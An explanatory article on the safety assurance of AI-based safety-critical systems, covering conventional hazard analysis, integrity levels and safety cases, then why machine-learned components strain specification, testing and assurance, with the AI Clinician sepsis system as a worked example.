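# Safety assurance of AI-based safety-critical systems

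## What safety assurance means and how conventional engineering provides it

Safety assurance is the work of establishing and communicating justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptably low in its context of use. It is part of engineering safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, reactors, cars and medical devices, whose failure could cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering to around 1950, when space flight and some military programmes brought new dangers, and the first methods for safety-related software to the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians for a car or recommends a treatment to a doctor. Whether conventional assurance still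 works for these components depends a good deal on what it bases confidence on.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

In conventional safety engineering, harm means primarily physical injury to people, but also damage to property and, more recently, to psychological health and the environment. A hazard is a condition or situation that could lead to harm. McDermid, Jia and Habli give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. This may not injure the patient, because a nurse may notice the error or the patient may tolerate the dose. Engineers design many protections to keep a hazard from leading to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and engineers often multiply the two.

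No one can eliminate risk, so someone must decide how much is acceptable. Regulators and insurers consider both the statistics and public fear when they set limits. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) puts typical annual deaths in the United States at over 400,000 from medical errors, 35,000 on the roads and none in airliner crashes. Yet the public fears airliner crashes out of proportion to the deaths they cause, because exposure is involuntary and many people die at once. In civil aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", and official guidance gives a figure of about one in a billion per flight hour as an aid to judgment. Other industries ask for risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

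Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. It depends on both the system and its setting. The same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where frail people move unpredictably around it, and a dependable off switch in a factory, where maintenance staff face most of the risk. Safety management is the ongoing work of finding hazards, judging their risk and controlling it. Safety assurance adds the reasons for believing that this work has succeeded.

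A system can be safe without assurance. Rushby borrows a case from Bertrand Russell in which Alice reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true, but only by luck. Similarly, if a device happens to contain no dangerous fault but nobody has examined it, users who believe it is safe are right only by luck.

Safety also differs from reliability, which is the tendency of a system to go on doing what its specification requires. A reliable system can be unsafe, as an accident at Warsaw in September 1993 showed. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, describes how an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain, banked to the right for a cross-wind that turned out to be a tail-wind. Deploying the spoilers or reverse thrust in the air could be catastrophic, so the software blocked both until it had signs that the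 aircraft was on the ground. In simplified form, the spoilers required either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, while reverse thrust required the weight. Neither condition was met, because only one main gear was on the runway and its wheel was sliding on water. The pilots had no manual override, the aircraft ran off the runway into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The software had worked exactly to its specification. A system can also be safe but unreliable. A drug pump that locks itself and sounds an alarm at the slightest irregularity is unreliable, but for many drugs it is safe. For a drug that keeps a patient's heart going, however, stopping the pump is itself a hazard.

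### Competing definitions of assurance and of AI safety

The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, *Systems and software engineering*, uses the phrase "grounds for justified confidence". Confidence is justified when it rests on reasons that another person can check, rather than on persuasion alone. According to the abstract of the 2019 edition (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019), those reasons are claims supported by argumentation and evidence.

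The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in its *Body of Knowledge definitions*, defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property" and safety assurance as justified confidence in safety. This differs slightly from the ISO definition, which equates assurance with the grounds for confidence, which can exist in documents, rather than with confidence that someone must hold. Rushby uses the word for the task of finding trustworthy means to justify belief. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance for AI as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. It also requires the system to stay within its defined scope and the confidence to last throughout the system's lifecycle, conditions that the shorter definitions leave implicit. The confidence must be sufficient for the relevant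 stakeholders.

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, proposes defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Most of this is the classic definition of safety, which Habli traces to William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk, but "caused by the use of AI" is new. Because of the word "use", the definition applies to a model working with particular people and machines, so a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. "Caused" covers direct causation, as when a network steers a car, and indirect causation, as when software advises a clinician who makes the final decision. Habli also treats acceptability as a social question (acceptable to whom, and given what else?) and wants the people who bear the risk to help answer it. The definition does not mention confidence, but freedom from unacceptable risk is almost never certain, so people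 can only assert it with some degree of confidence. Habli recommends using a safety case to do this.

McDermid, Jia and Habli state that conventional safety work has focused on physical harm, citing *AI Safety* (Habli and McDermid, 2024), a newsletter article from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body. The article describes traditional safety management as the prevention of accidental harm, and security as protection against malicious harm. It adds that the two overlap, since a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system misread it, and a malicious act then causes an ordinary collision. Habli and McDermid consider five possible scopes for AI safety. The widest includes every ethical, legal, political and economic harm, and might overwhelm safety engineers' methods. The narrowest covers only physical and psychological harm and damage to property and the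 environment, and they judge it too narrow. They prefer to keep those core harms as the outcomes that count, and to include bias, misinformation and similar problems where they contribute to one of them, even indirectly. A health screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin would fall within this scope, because missed disease is physical harm.

Not everyone who uses the term "AI safety" accepts that boundary. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the term has spread to systemic injustice and existential risk, and also to milder harms to mental wellbeing. The paper takes no position on whether this spread is progress. Conventional methods were built for the core harms, and their track record is in preventing those harms.

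### From a hazard to a safety case: the syringe pump

A syringe pump is a type of infusion pump that uses a motor to push a plunger at a rate set by a nurse. The US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 problem reports about infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. According to figures quoted by Hawkins and colleagues, about 1% of these reported deaths and 34% reported serious injuries. Manufacturers recalled infusion pumps 87 times in the same period. The simplified pump example below uses invented numbers to show the order of the work.

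Engineers begin by looking for hazards. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group applies a set of guidewords to each function of the system and asks what would follow. For a pump that delivers a drug, "omission" means it delivers nothing when the patient needs the drug, "commission" means it runs when it should be off, "too much" means an overdose, and "other than" means the wrong drug. The overdose will serve as the example hazard.

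The next technique, fault tree analysis, works downwards from a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose the motor controller runs too fast once in 10,000 hours. A separate cut-off should then stop the motor, but it fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. An overdose by this route requires both failures, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ to get 10⁻⁷ per hour. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose instead that the controller and the cut-off both rely on one sensor to measure the plunger's speed, and that the sensor reads low once in 100,000 hours. When it does, the controller speeds up and the cut-off doesn't act. Because this fault can cause an overdose by itself, it joins the tree through an OR gate and its rate is added, which raises the total to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times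 the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and in this pump it is also a single point of failure.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure up to its effect on the whole device. For the keypad, this reveals a fault that the FDA has recorded as "key bounce", in which the software reads one keystroke as several and a rate of 10 mL per hour becomes 100. The cut-off in the imagined pump gives no protection against this fault, because it compares the plunger's speed with the rate the keypad supplied, and the two agree. Neither analysis is complete by itself, because a fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of while reasoning down from the hazard, and FMEA considers failures one at a time and can miss combinations.

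The findings become derived safety requirements, which nobody asked for at the outset but which the analysis shows to be necessary. The cut-off must have its own sensor. The software must ignore a second signal from the same key within a stated number of milliseconds of the first. The pump must not accept a rate above the limit for the selected drug until a nurse confirms it. Unlike "the software shall be safe", each of these requirements is specific enough to test.

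For the sensor an engineer can look up or measure a failure rate. Key bounce has no such rate, because nothing wears out: every pump with that software has the flaw from the day of delivery. The York definitions separate random failures, which have mostly physical causes and which statistical models can describe, from systematic failures, which come from flaws in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance. Software failures are systematic. Engineers still like to set a single numerical target for hardware and software together, as Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, observe, and the usual way to deal with the software's part is an integrity level. This is a grade, set by the risk that a function carries, which fixes how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. Civil aviation has one of the clearest schemes. Its software guideline, DO-178C, lists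 objectives for which a developer must produce evidence, and the number rises with the consequences of failure. Rushby gives the counts:

| Worst effect of failure | Guide figure per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of these, checked by people independent of the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
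| Minor | – | D | 26 | 5 |

A system's architecture can lower the level that a component needs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a computerised protection system shares its task with a hard-wired one. Assessors judged that the two would fail independently, so they could set less demanding requirements for the computerised system than if it had worked alone. The pump's cut-off could similarly lower the level that the controller needs, once the cut-off has its own sensor.

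Verification then checks that the pump meets its requirements. The team simulates bouncing keys, deliberately freezes the sensor, reviews the code, and at the highest levels may prove mathematically that the program matches its specification. According to Rushby, assurance has to support four claims: the requirements express what the customer intends; the assumptions describe the world correctly; the specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions; and the implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions. Engineers call work on the first two validation and work on the last two verification. Testing against the specification would not have prevented the Warsaw accident, because the fault was in the assumption that an aircraft on the ground always has weight on both gears or fast-turning wheels.

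Last comes the safety case. In the definition that McDermid, Jia and Habli give, it is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, for the claim that a system is acceptably safe when people use it for one stated application in one stated environment. What this adds to Habli's definition of safety is the obligation to argue, and to name the application and the environment for which the argument holds. Many engineers draw the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its claims are called goals. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, context and assumptions mark the conditions under which the argument applies, and a solution points to an item of evidence. In the diagrams of McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, lozenges hold the context and circles the solutions. A fragment for the pump, in words, would run:

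- Goal 1: The pump is acceptably safe for giving drugs to adult patients on a hospital ward.
  - Context: the list of approved drugs, and the hospital's definition of acceptable risk.
  - Assumption: trained nurses set the pump and respond to its alarms.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard that the hazard study identified.
    - Goal 2: The risk of an overdose is acceptably low.
      - Strategy: argue over each cause in the fault tree.
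        - Goal 3: No single sensor fault can cause an overdose. Solutions: the FMEA table and the fault-injection results.
        - Goal 4: The software does not turn one keystroke into several. Solutions: the keypad test report and an independent code review.
    - Goal 5: The hazard study found all the significant hazards. Solution: the record of the study, with the experience of those who took part.

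Goal 5 is easy to leave out, but the rest of the argument depends on it. If the group never considered the hazard of a wrong drug, the pump can still kill someone even when the safety case covers overdoses flawlessly. The assumption about nurses is also open to doubt, since conditions on a ward at night may not match it.

### The "4+1" principles

Standards for safety-related software differ in vocabulary and detail between industries. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified four principles that the standards share, and a fifth that governs the other four. They mainly compared DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars, and IEC 61508, which applies across industries.

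| Principle | Measures that usually meet it | How the three standards treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements cover what the software could contribute to hazards | HAZOP and fault trees at system level; safety requirements allocated to the software | All link hazards to requirements; DO-178C relies partly on a companion standard |
| 2. The intent of those requirements survives as designers break them into detail | Traceability from level to level; validation at each step | Traceability everywhere; little on recording the reasons behind it |
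| 3. The software meets its safety requirements | Tests, reviews, analysis, formal proof | The best-covered principle |
| 4. Developers find and control hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces | Hazard analysis of the software design; checks for development errors | The weakest area: no explicit hazard analysis of the software |
| 4+1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Integrity levels; stronger and more independent evidence for riskier functions | Present in all, on differing scales |

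Key bounce falls under the first principle and Warsaw under the second. For the third, Hawkins and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander. NASA lost it in 1999, probably because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

The fourth principle concerns hazards that the requirements don't cover, which makes it harder to grasp. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its crew false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a back-up. But restarting the unit erased the record of the fault, so when the back-up also failed, the software returned to the broken accelerometer. Nobody had specified this behaviour. It resulted from a design decision about what the unit should keep in memory, and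 only a hazard analysis of the design would have exposed it. The principle also covers simple implementation errors. In the first Gulf war, a loss of precision in a number conversion contributed to a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

Engineers use the final principle to decide where to spend their effort. The 777's primary flight computer is the only means of controlling the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw, so its developers built it with triple redundancy and supported it with extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. But more evidence does not automatically mean more confidence. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether a type of evidence suits the claim, and then whether the particular item can be trusted, given who produced it, with which tools and under what review. In *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, they use the principles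 as a basis for software safety arguments, so that each principle becomes a claim the developer has to support.

The standards differ even on how to measure criticality. IEC 61508 sets the integrity level by how much a function must reduce risk. The aviation guideline puts more weight on severity, and the automotive standard also considers whether a driver could still control the vehicle. An integrity level is therefore a convention within one industry and does not transfer directly to another.

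### Compliance and argument as grounds for confidence

A regulator can obtain assurance in two ways. Under a prescriptive regime, the standard specifies what the developer must do or what evidence it must produce, and the assessor checks that nothing is missing. DO-178C broadly works this way. Under a goal-setting regime, the regulator specifies what the developer must achieve, for instance that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, and the developer chooses how to achieve it and defends that choice in a safety case. The nuclear industry was the first to write explicit safety cases, in the 1950s, and researchers at York and the consultancy Adelard developed much of the current theory in the 1990s. Most newer standards for autonomous systems also set goals.

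Prescriptive standards record an industry's experience in a form that a small company can follow, and two assessors looking at the same file will tend to agree. Their weakness is that they leave the safety argument unwritten. Following a standard supports a claim of safety only if the activities it lists make dangerous faults less likely. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, identify this as an assumption, that software developed to a higher integrity level will be less prone to critical failures, and report that earlier work had questioned it. A safety case makes the reasoning explicit, but assessing an argument is harder than working through a checklist. Developers can also collect only the evidence that supports their conclusion, a criticism that has its own literature. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, favours combining the two approaches, because people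 who rely on compliance alone overlook disagreements between standards, and people who rely on their own safety case alone may ignore the lessons those standards contain.

Compliance satisfied people for so long mostly because of the safety record. Rushby reports that, up to 2017, investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, though some of these events implicated the requirements given to the developers, which a different guideline covers. But the record alone does not explain how a list of activities can support a target like one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which no test programme could demonstrate directly.

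Rushby offers an explanation that uses two probabilities. One is the assessors' confidence that the system contains no relevant fault at all, written p_nf (for "non-faulty"). The other is the chance that the system fails on a given occasion if it does contain a fault, written p_F|f. A system without faults cannot fail, in this sense of the word, so the probability of failure on a single occasion is

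p_F|f × (1 − p_nf).

Early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that a fault was present, setting p_nf to zero, and then required enough random testing to show that p_F|f was below one in 1,000. Had they been willing to credit good development with a p_nf of 0.9, testing to one in 100 would have given the same result at much lower cost. For an aircraft type, what matters is the chance of getting through all n flights of its working life without a failure:

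p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. If development to the standard justifies 90% confidence that there are no critical faults, the chance of a whole lifetime without critical failure is at least 90%, however many flights that involves. Evidence about the development process can therefore support a claim too strong to establish by testing.

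Ninety per cent confidence that an aircraft type has no faults is not enough for an industry with many types, since among ten of them one would probably have a fault. Rushby argues that certification never had to provide all the necessary confidence by itself. At first a few aircraft fly for a few months. Their clean record supports confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet, and investigators examine every incident so that the regulator can order repairs. On this account, compliance gave reasonable grounds for confidence because it was combined with slow introduction, honest reporting and the power to ground a fleet.

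The 90% figure is a judgment, and the model does not show that the 71 objectives deliver it. Rushby concedes that nobody has a good account of why the guidelines work or why the committees that wrote and revised them chose these objectives. This gap was tolerable while aircraft software changed slowly, because what had worked on the last aircraft type would probably work on the next. It becomes a practical problem when the technology changes, because engineers who do not know which objectives produced the confidence cannot tell which ones a new kind of component can do without.

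## What changes when behaviour is learned from data

Conventional assurance assumes that engineers write down a program's behaviour, first as requirements and then as code. In supervised learning, a common way to build a learned component, they write down much less. They collect examples, each of which pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with a label y, such as "pedestrian". *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the labels as the output of an unknown function f and describes learning as the search for a function h that approximates f. Engineers choose the general form of h, often a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training program repeatedly runs the examples through the network, calculates a "loss" that measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts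 the parameters to reduce it. The aim is for h to generalise, that is, to give good outputs for inputs outside the training set. A single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values, so the examples cover only a tiny part of what a camera might deliver. Engineers do not write the rule that h follows, and for most networks they cannot read it from the parameters after training.

### The assumptions that training undermines

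Several assumptions that hold for ordinary software fail for software of this kind, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Each of the "4+1" principles depends on one of them:

| Conventional assurance assumes that | Principle that depends on it |
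|---|---|
| Engineers can state the correct behaviour for every input | 1. Safety requirements cover what the software could contribute to hazards |
| Reviewers can trace behaviour back to design decisions | 2. The intent of the requirements survives as designers add detail |
| Tests at well-chosen inputs also tell engineers about the inputs in between | 3. The software meets its safety requirements |
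| Engineers can find an error's cause and remove it without disturbing the rest | 4. Developers control hazardous behaviour that the design introduces |
| A careful process removes systematic faults | 4+1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk |

A reviewer of the syringe pump's software can start from the requirement about repeated keystrokes and find the few lines of code that enforce it, but a trained network has no such lines. Its response to one image depends on many parameters at once, and those parameters were learned from the whole training set, so Adelard considers it very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute a failure to a particular weight. The word "fault" also fits badly, and Adelard prefers "error" for any behaviour that departs from the design intent. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and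 Hawkins, 2025) surveys research on this problem and finds few concrete solutions. One proposal, by Aravantinos and Diehl, replaces low-level requirements with the training set, the network's architecture and the settings of the training run. An auditor could trace those but would still not know why they produced the network's behaviour.

Testing is harder for a related reason. Suppose the pump must refuse any rate above 50 mL per hour. A tester who tries 49, 50 and 51 can reasonably infer the result at 30 or 70, because the code compares one number with another. For an image classifier, the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" may be too complicated to locate. Behaviour away from the boundary isn't predictable either, and Adelard notes that AI algorithms have shown defects far from any expected edge case. How far a large number of tests can make up for this unpredictability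 is a statistical question, and the number a team can run is limited because people usually have to label each test input or judge each output.

Errors are also harder to repair in a learned system. A programmer who fixes key bounce changes a few lines and checks that the rest still works. If a detector misses cyclists at dusk, engineers can add pictures of cyclists at dusk and retrain it, but this may change the network's response to every other image. Adelard expects such changes to introduce new errors, and notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model. Any change to the data or the training process is therefore likely to require complete revalidation. Adelard concludes that removing every error is effectively impossible.

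The errors that remain are systematic in principle, like key bounce. A network that doesn't learn during operation will produce the same wrong output each time it receives the same input. But nobody can describe in advance which inputs will cause an error, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. Engineers can then use failure rates, but whereas a sensor wears out at roughly the same rate in any pump, a network's failure rate depends on how often it receives difficult inputs, and so on where people use it. Redundancy also helps less than an engineer might expect, because two networks that learned from the same flawed data may fail on the same image. Multiplying their failure rates, as in the pump's fault tree, would then give a figure far too low.

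The assumption about process supported p_nf, the confidence in Rushby's formula that the software contains no relevant fault. But *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) treats residual errors as inevitable in any realistic learned component. If those errors matter for safety, p_nf is close to zero, leaving only the part of the formula that shrinks with every flight. A higher integrity level can still require more care from developers, but that care no longer justifies the same confidence. Adelard reaches a similar conclusion from the standards. In conventional development, developers use each phase to find and remove faults from earlier phases. They cannot do this with a trained model, so complying with a good standard would bring only limited benefits, even if the industry could agree on one.

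Adelard judges that an AI component cannot at present achieve the reliability of conventional software, and that the problems of specification and testing are effectively insurmountable for all but the simplest applications. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites earlier work in which researchers built a convincing safety argument for a learned function. They had chosen a simple function and a simple learning method, and they could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. The difficulty therefore comes less from learning itself than from the complicated tasks people want to use it for. Adelard does not recommend banning AI components from nuclear plants. A licensee may still be able to justify one that removes more risk than it adds, for instance by keeping workers away from radiation.

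### The specification problem

According to Adelard, requirements for AI components stay incomplete because if engineers could determine the right output for every possible input, they could probably program the component directly and would not need AI. They use learning for tasks such as finding people in an image, where they can recognise a right answer but cannot write a rule that produces it. The requirement they write is short and general, such as "identify the humans in this picture".

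The semantic gap is the difference between such a sentence and what its author has in mind. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* takes the term from Bergenhem and colleagues, who define it as the gap between intended and specified functionality. It arises when people's intentions are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the explicit specification. Its causes include an environment too complex to predict, such as a city street, and the unpredictability of the system itself and of its interactions with other machines and people. The gap also widens when a machine takes over decisions from a human who understood the context. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child follows it, without having been instructed to.

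Conventional software has a semantic gap too. In the Warsaw case, the engineers meant "the aircraft is on the ground" and wrote conditions about weight and wheel speed. After the accident exposed the mistake, an engineer could read those conditions and identify the wrong one. A specification for a pedestrian detector has fewer explicit conditions to check. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite research that calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. Engineers can decide whether it includes someone in a wheelchair, a worker halfway out of a manhole or a person pushing a bicycle once someone raises the case, but they cannot list every such case.

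In practice, data fills the gap. Adelard states that training data ultimately drives the component's behaviour and therefore provides its specification. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* similarly calls the datasets an implicit specification. This is largely right, since changing the labels changes what the component does, but a dataset specifies the answer only for the examples it contains. The training algorithm determines the component's behaviour on every other input, in ways that nobody chose.

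A system can learn the wrong answer from its training data, or the right answer for the wrong reason. Adelard describes a medical algorithm that should learn to spot anomalies in X-ray images. If most of the positive examples came from one hospital, the algorithm could learn to detect the hospital's name in the image instead, even if all the labels were correct. Testers often miss this problem because they usually create the test set by splitting off part of the original data, where the hospital's name also predicts the answer. In conventional development, testers compare the program with a separately written specification. Here the training data serves as the specification, and the test data comes from the same source, so both have the same defects.

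People also do not always label consistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. The figure may be higher or lower for road images. Because the labellers were disagreeing with their own earlier labels, better communication between colleagues would not have removed the problem. A structured labelling tool did improve consistency in that research.

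### How engineers write requirements for learned components

Engineers usually write requirements for a learned component as performance thresholds, because they can't require it to be correct every time. Adelard advises them to state the range of inputs the component should handle and the performance they will accept within that range, which may differ between types of error. For a component that detects structural defects, they could set a stricter threshold for large cracks than for small ones, and they may tolerate false alarms more than misses.

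Choosing what to measure is difficult. A common measure is recall, the share of real cases that the component finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives).

A detector that finds 99 of 100 pedestrians has a recall of 0.99. Recall is relevant to safety, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins warn that high recall doesn't translate directly into safe operation, nor low recall into unsafe operation. Two detectors with the same recall can differ in how dangerous they are. If one occasionally misses people who are far away but finds them a moment later, and the other always misses people who are lying in the road, only the second is likely to kill someone.

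A requirement can also lose its intent when it is translated from distances on the road into measurements on an image. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a car must locate a stop sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position. The network returns a rectangle on an image, and developers normally judge it by how much it overlaps with a rectangle that a person drew. The principle of preserving intent requires somebody to show that enough overlap on the image means an error of less than 1.2 metres on the road. A simple trace link between the two requirements would not satisfy it.

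Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions vary. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no formal definition that researchers share, and much of the work addresses particular disturbances, such as image noise or deliberate attacks. One team proposed a human benchmark, under which the network should recognise an object in an altered image if a driver still can. This is a sensible minimum, but it bases the requirement on human ability rather than on what the network must do. Context also matters, since missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty motorway than on a busy one.

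The survey concludes that these weaknesses make each other worse. An unclear concept leads to inconsistent labels, which make the model less robust, and each round of retraining makes the link to the original requirement harder to maintain. The survey also says that AMLAS, a method Hawkins helped to write for arguing the safety of learned components, sets out what developers need to show about requirements but doesn't explain in detail how to write them.

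### Assurance uncertainty

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* expresses the goal of assurance as a contract. Let i be an input, M(i) the model's output, A the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system, and G the guarantees that the model must satisfy. The ideal contract is that, for every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

In words, whenever the assumptions hold, the output satisfies the guarantees. For a pedestrian detector, A might include daylight and a clean lens, and G might require the detector to locate every person within 20 centimetres. Because some errors will remain, the realistic version is a probability:

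P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest success rate that society or a regulator will accept. The probability has to reflect how often each kind of input occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work.

Each symbol in the second formula stands for something that engineers don't fully know. They may have left out an assumption. They usually can't measure G directly, so they infer it from properties they can measure, such as recall. And they never know exactly how often each kind of input occurs. In an invented example, a detector fails on 1% of ordinary images and on 20% of images with low sun. If low sun makes up 2% of the test set, the measured failure rate is about 1.4%. That rate is accurate for the test set, but the same network would fail on 4.8% of images on a road where low sun makes up 20%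 of them.

Assurance uncertainty is this lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. It differs from a functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in what a system was specified to do or is able to do. The detector's weakness in low sun is a functional insufficiency. The engineers do not know how that weakness affects the real failure rate, and this is assurance uncertainty, which would exist even if the real rate were acceptable.

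Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only part of the uncertainty. A larger test set narrows the confidence interval around the measured rate, but it does not show whether the test set resembles conditions on the road, or whether the measured property has much to do with collisions. For this reason, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* combines statistical evidence with qualitative argument about the assumptions, both of which developers are expected to keep refining after deployment. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, also trace the gap between AI-based and conventional systems to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument. They propose extensions to conventional methods that, in combination, "may go some way to reducing these gaps".

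### The AI Clinician: specifying a dangerous dose

The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right balance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the developers split the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 patient states. For each state, the system suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor.

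The system learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program seeks to maximise a reward instead of matching labels. The reward, which acted as the specification, was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if the patient had died. Doctors want patients to survive, but rewarding survival does not define which doses are too dangerous to give along the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes the same problem in general-purpose models, whose training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend.

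Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, explain why nobody could write the rest down. Practice varies between clinicians and changes over time, and some of the information doctors use never enters the electronic record. Patients lose fluid in ways that nobody can record electronically, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient even when any doctor could see that the patient already had too much. It also bases each recommendation only on the patient's present state, so it could suggest a sudden change in vasopressor dose that goes against usual practice.

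Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert clinicians and the medical literature to define four "obviously" dangerous decisions, rather than the best dose. The decisions covered too little and too much of each drug, and they revised the definitions over several rounds. They then counted how often doctors in the historical records had made these decisions. The blood pressures in the table are averages over the heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

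| Decision | Patient's condition | How often doctors did this |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Blood pressure above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 times (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | 356 of 661 times (54%) |
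| Highest fluid dose, above 240 mL per hour | Blood pressure 75 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure 15 or higher | 3,517 of 9,409 times (37%) |

It is odd that intensive care doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, since doing so seems obviously dangerous. Some may have been short of time. But Festor and colleagues found that this was more likely when patients were less sick, and suggest that the doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data, and a few conditions call for unusually high blood pressure. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The safety requirement also had a semantic gap, because the experts meant "dangerously low and wrongly untreated" but could only write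 "below 55 and untreated".

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these unsafe decisions than the doctors in three of the four scenarios. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each unsafe decision, a penalty they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained system recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original system.

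This shows that a safety requirement can influence training, but that the influence can be weak. In conventional software, "never give the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above 95" would be a few lines of code, and a breach would be a bug. As a training penalty, the rule became one consideration among others, and the retrained system still made unsafe recommendations in 1.9% of cases. A separate runtime monitor could block such a dose. The researchers counted recommendations in old records and did not assess whether following them would have harmed patients. They describe the system as a proof of concept and name hazards not yet covered, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

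*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea of an unsafe dose in a later experiment with 38 physicians. The physicians treated a mannequin and received advice that the researchers had invented but presented as coming from an AI. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers acknowledge that the unsafe doses may have been easier to catch because they were extreme. Doses between clearly dangerous and clearly safe remain a concern, because the written requirements don't cover them and doctors have the least reason to object to them.

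### Replies to the specification problem

Many safety engineers think the best reply is to specify only the safety-relevant part of the behaviour, an idea Festor's team relied on. Paterson and colleagues limit their method to requirements that affect operational safety, and Salay and Czarnecki, whose work Shahbeigi and Hawkins discuss, propose partial specifications for learned components. This leaves much less to specify. For example, experts can identify some very harmful doses of vasopressor even though nobody knows the ideal dose for each patient.

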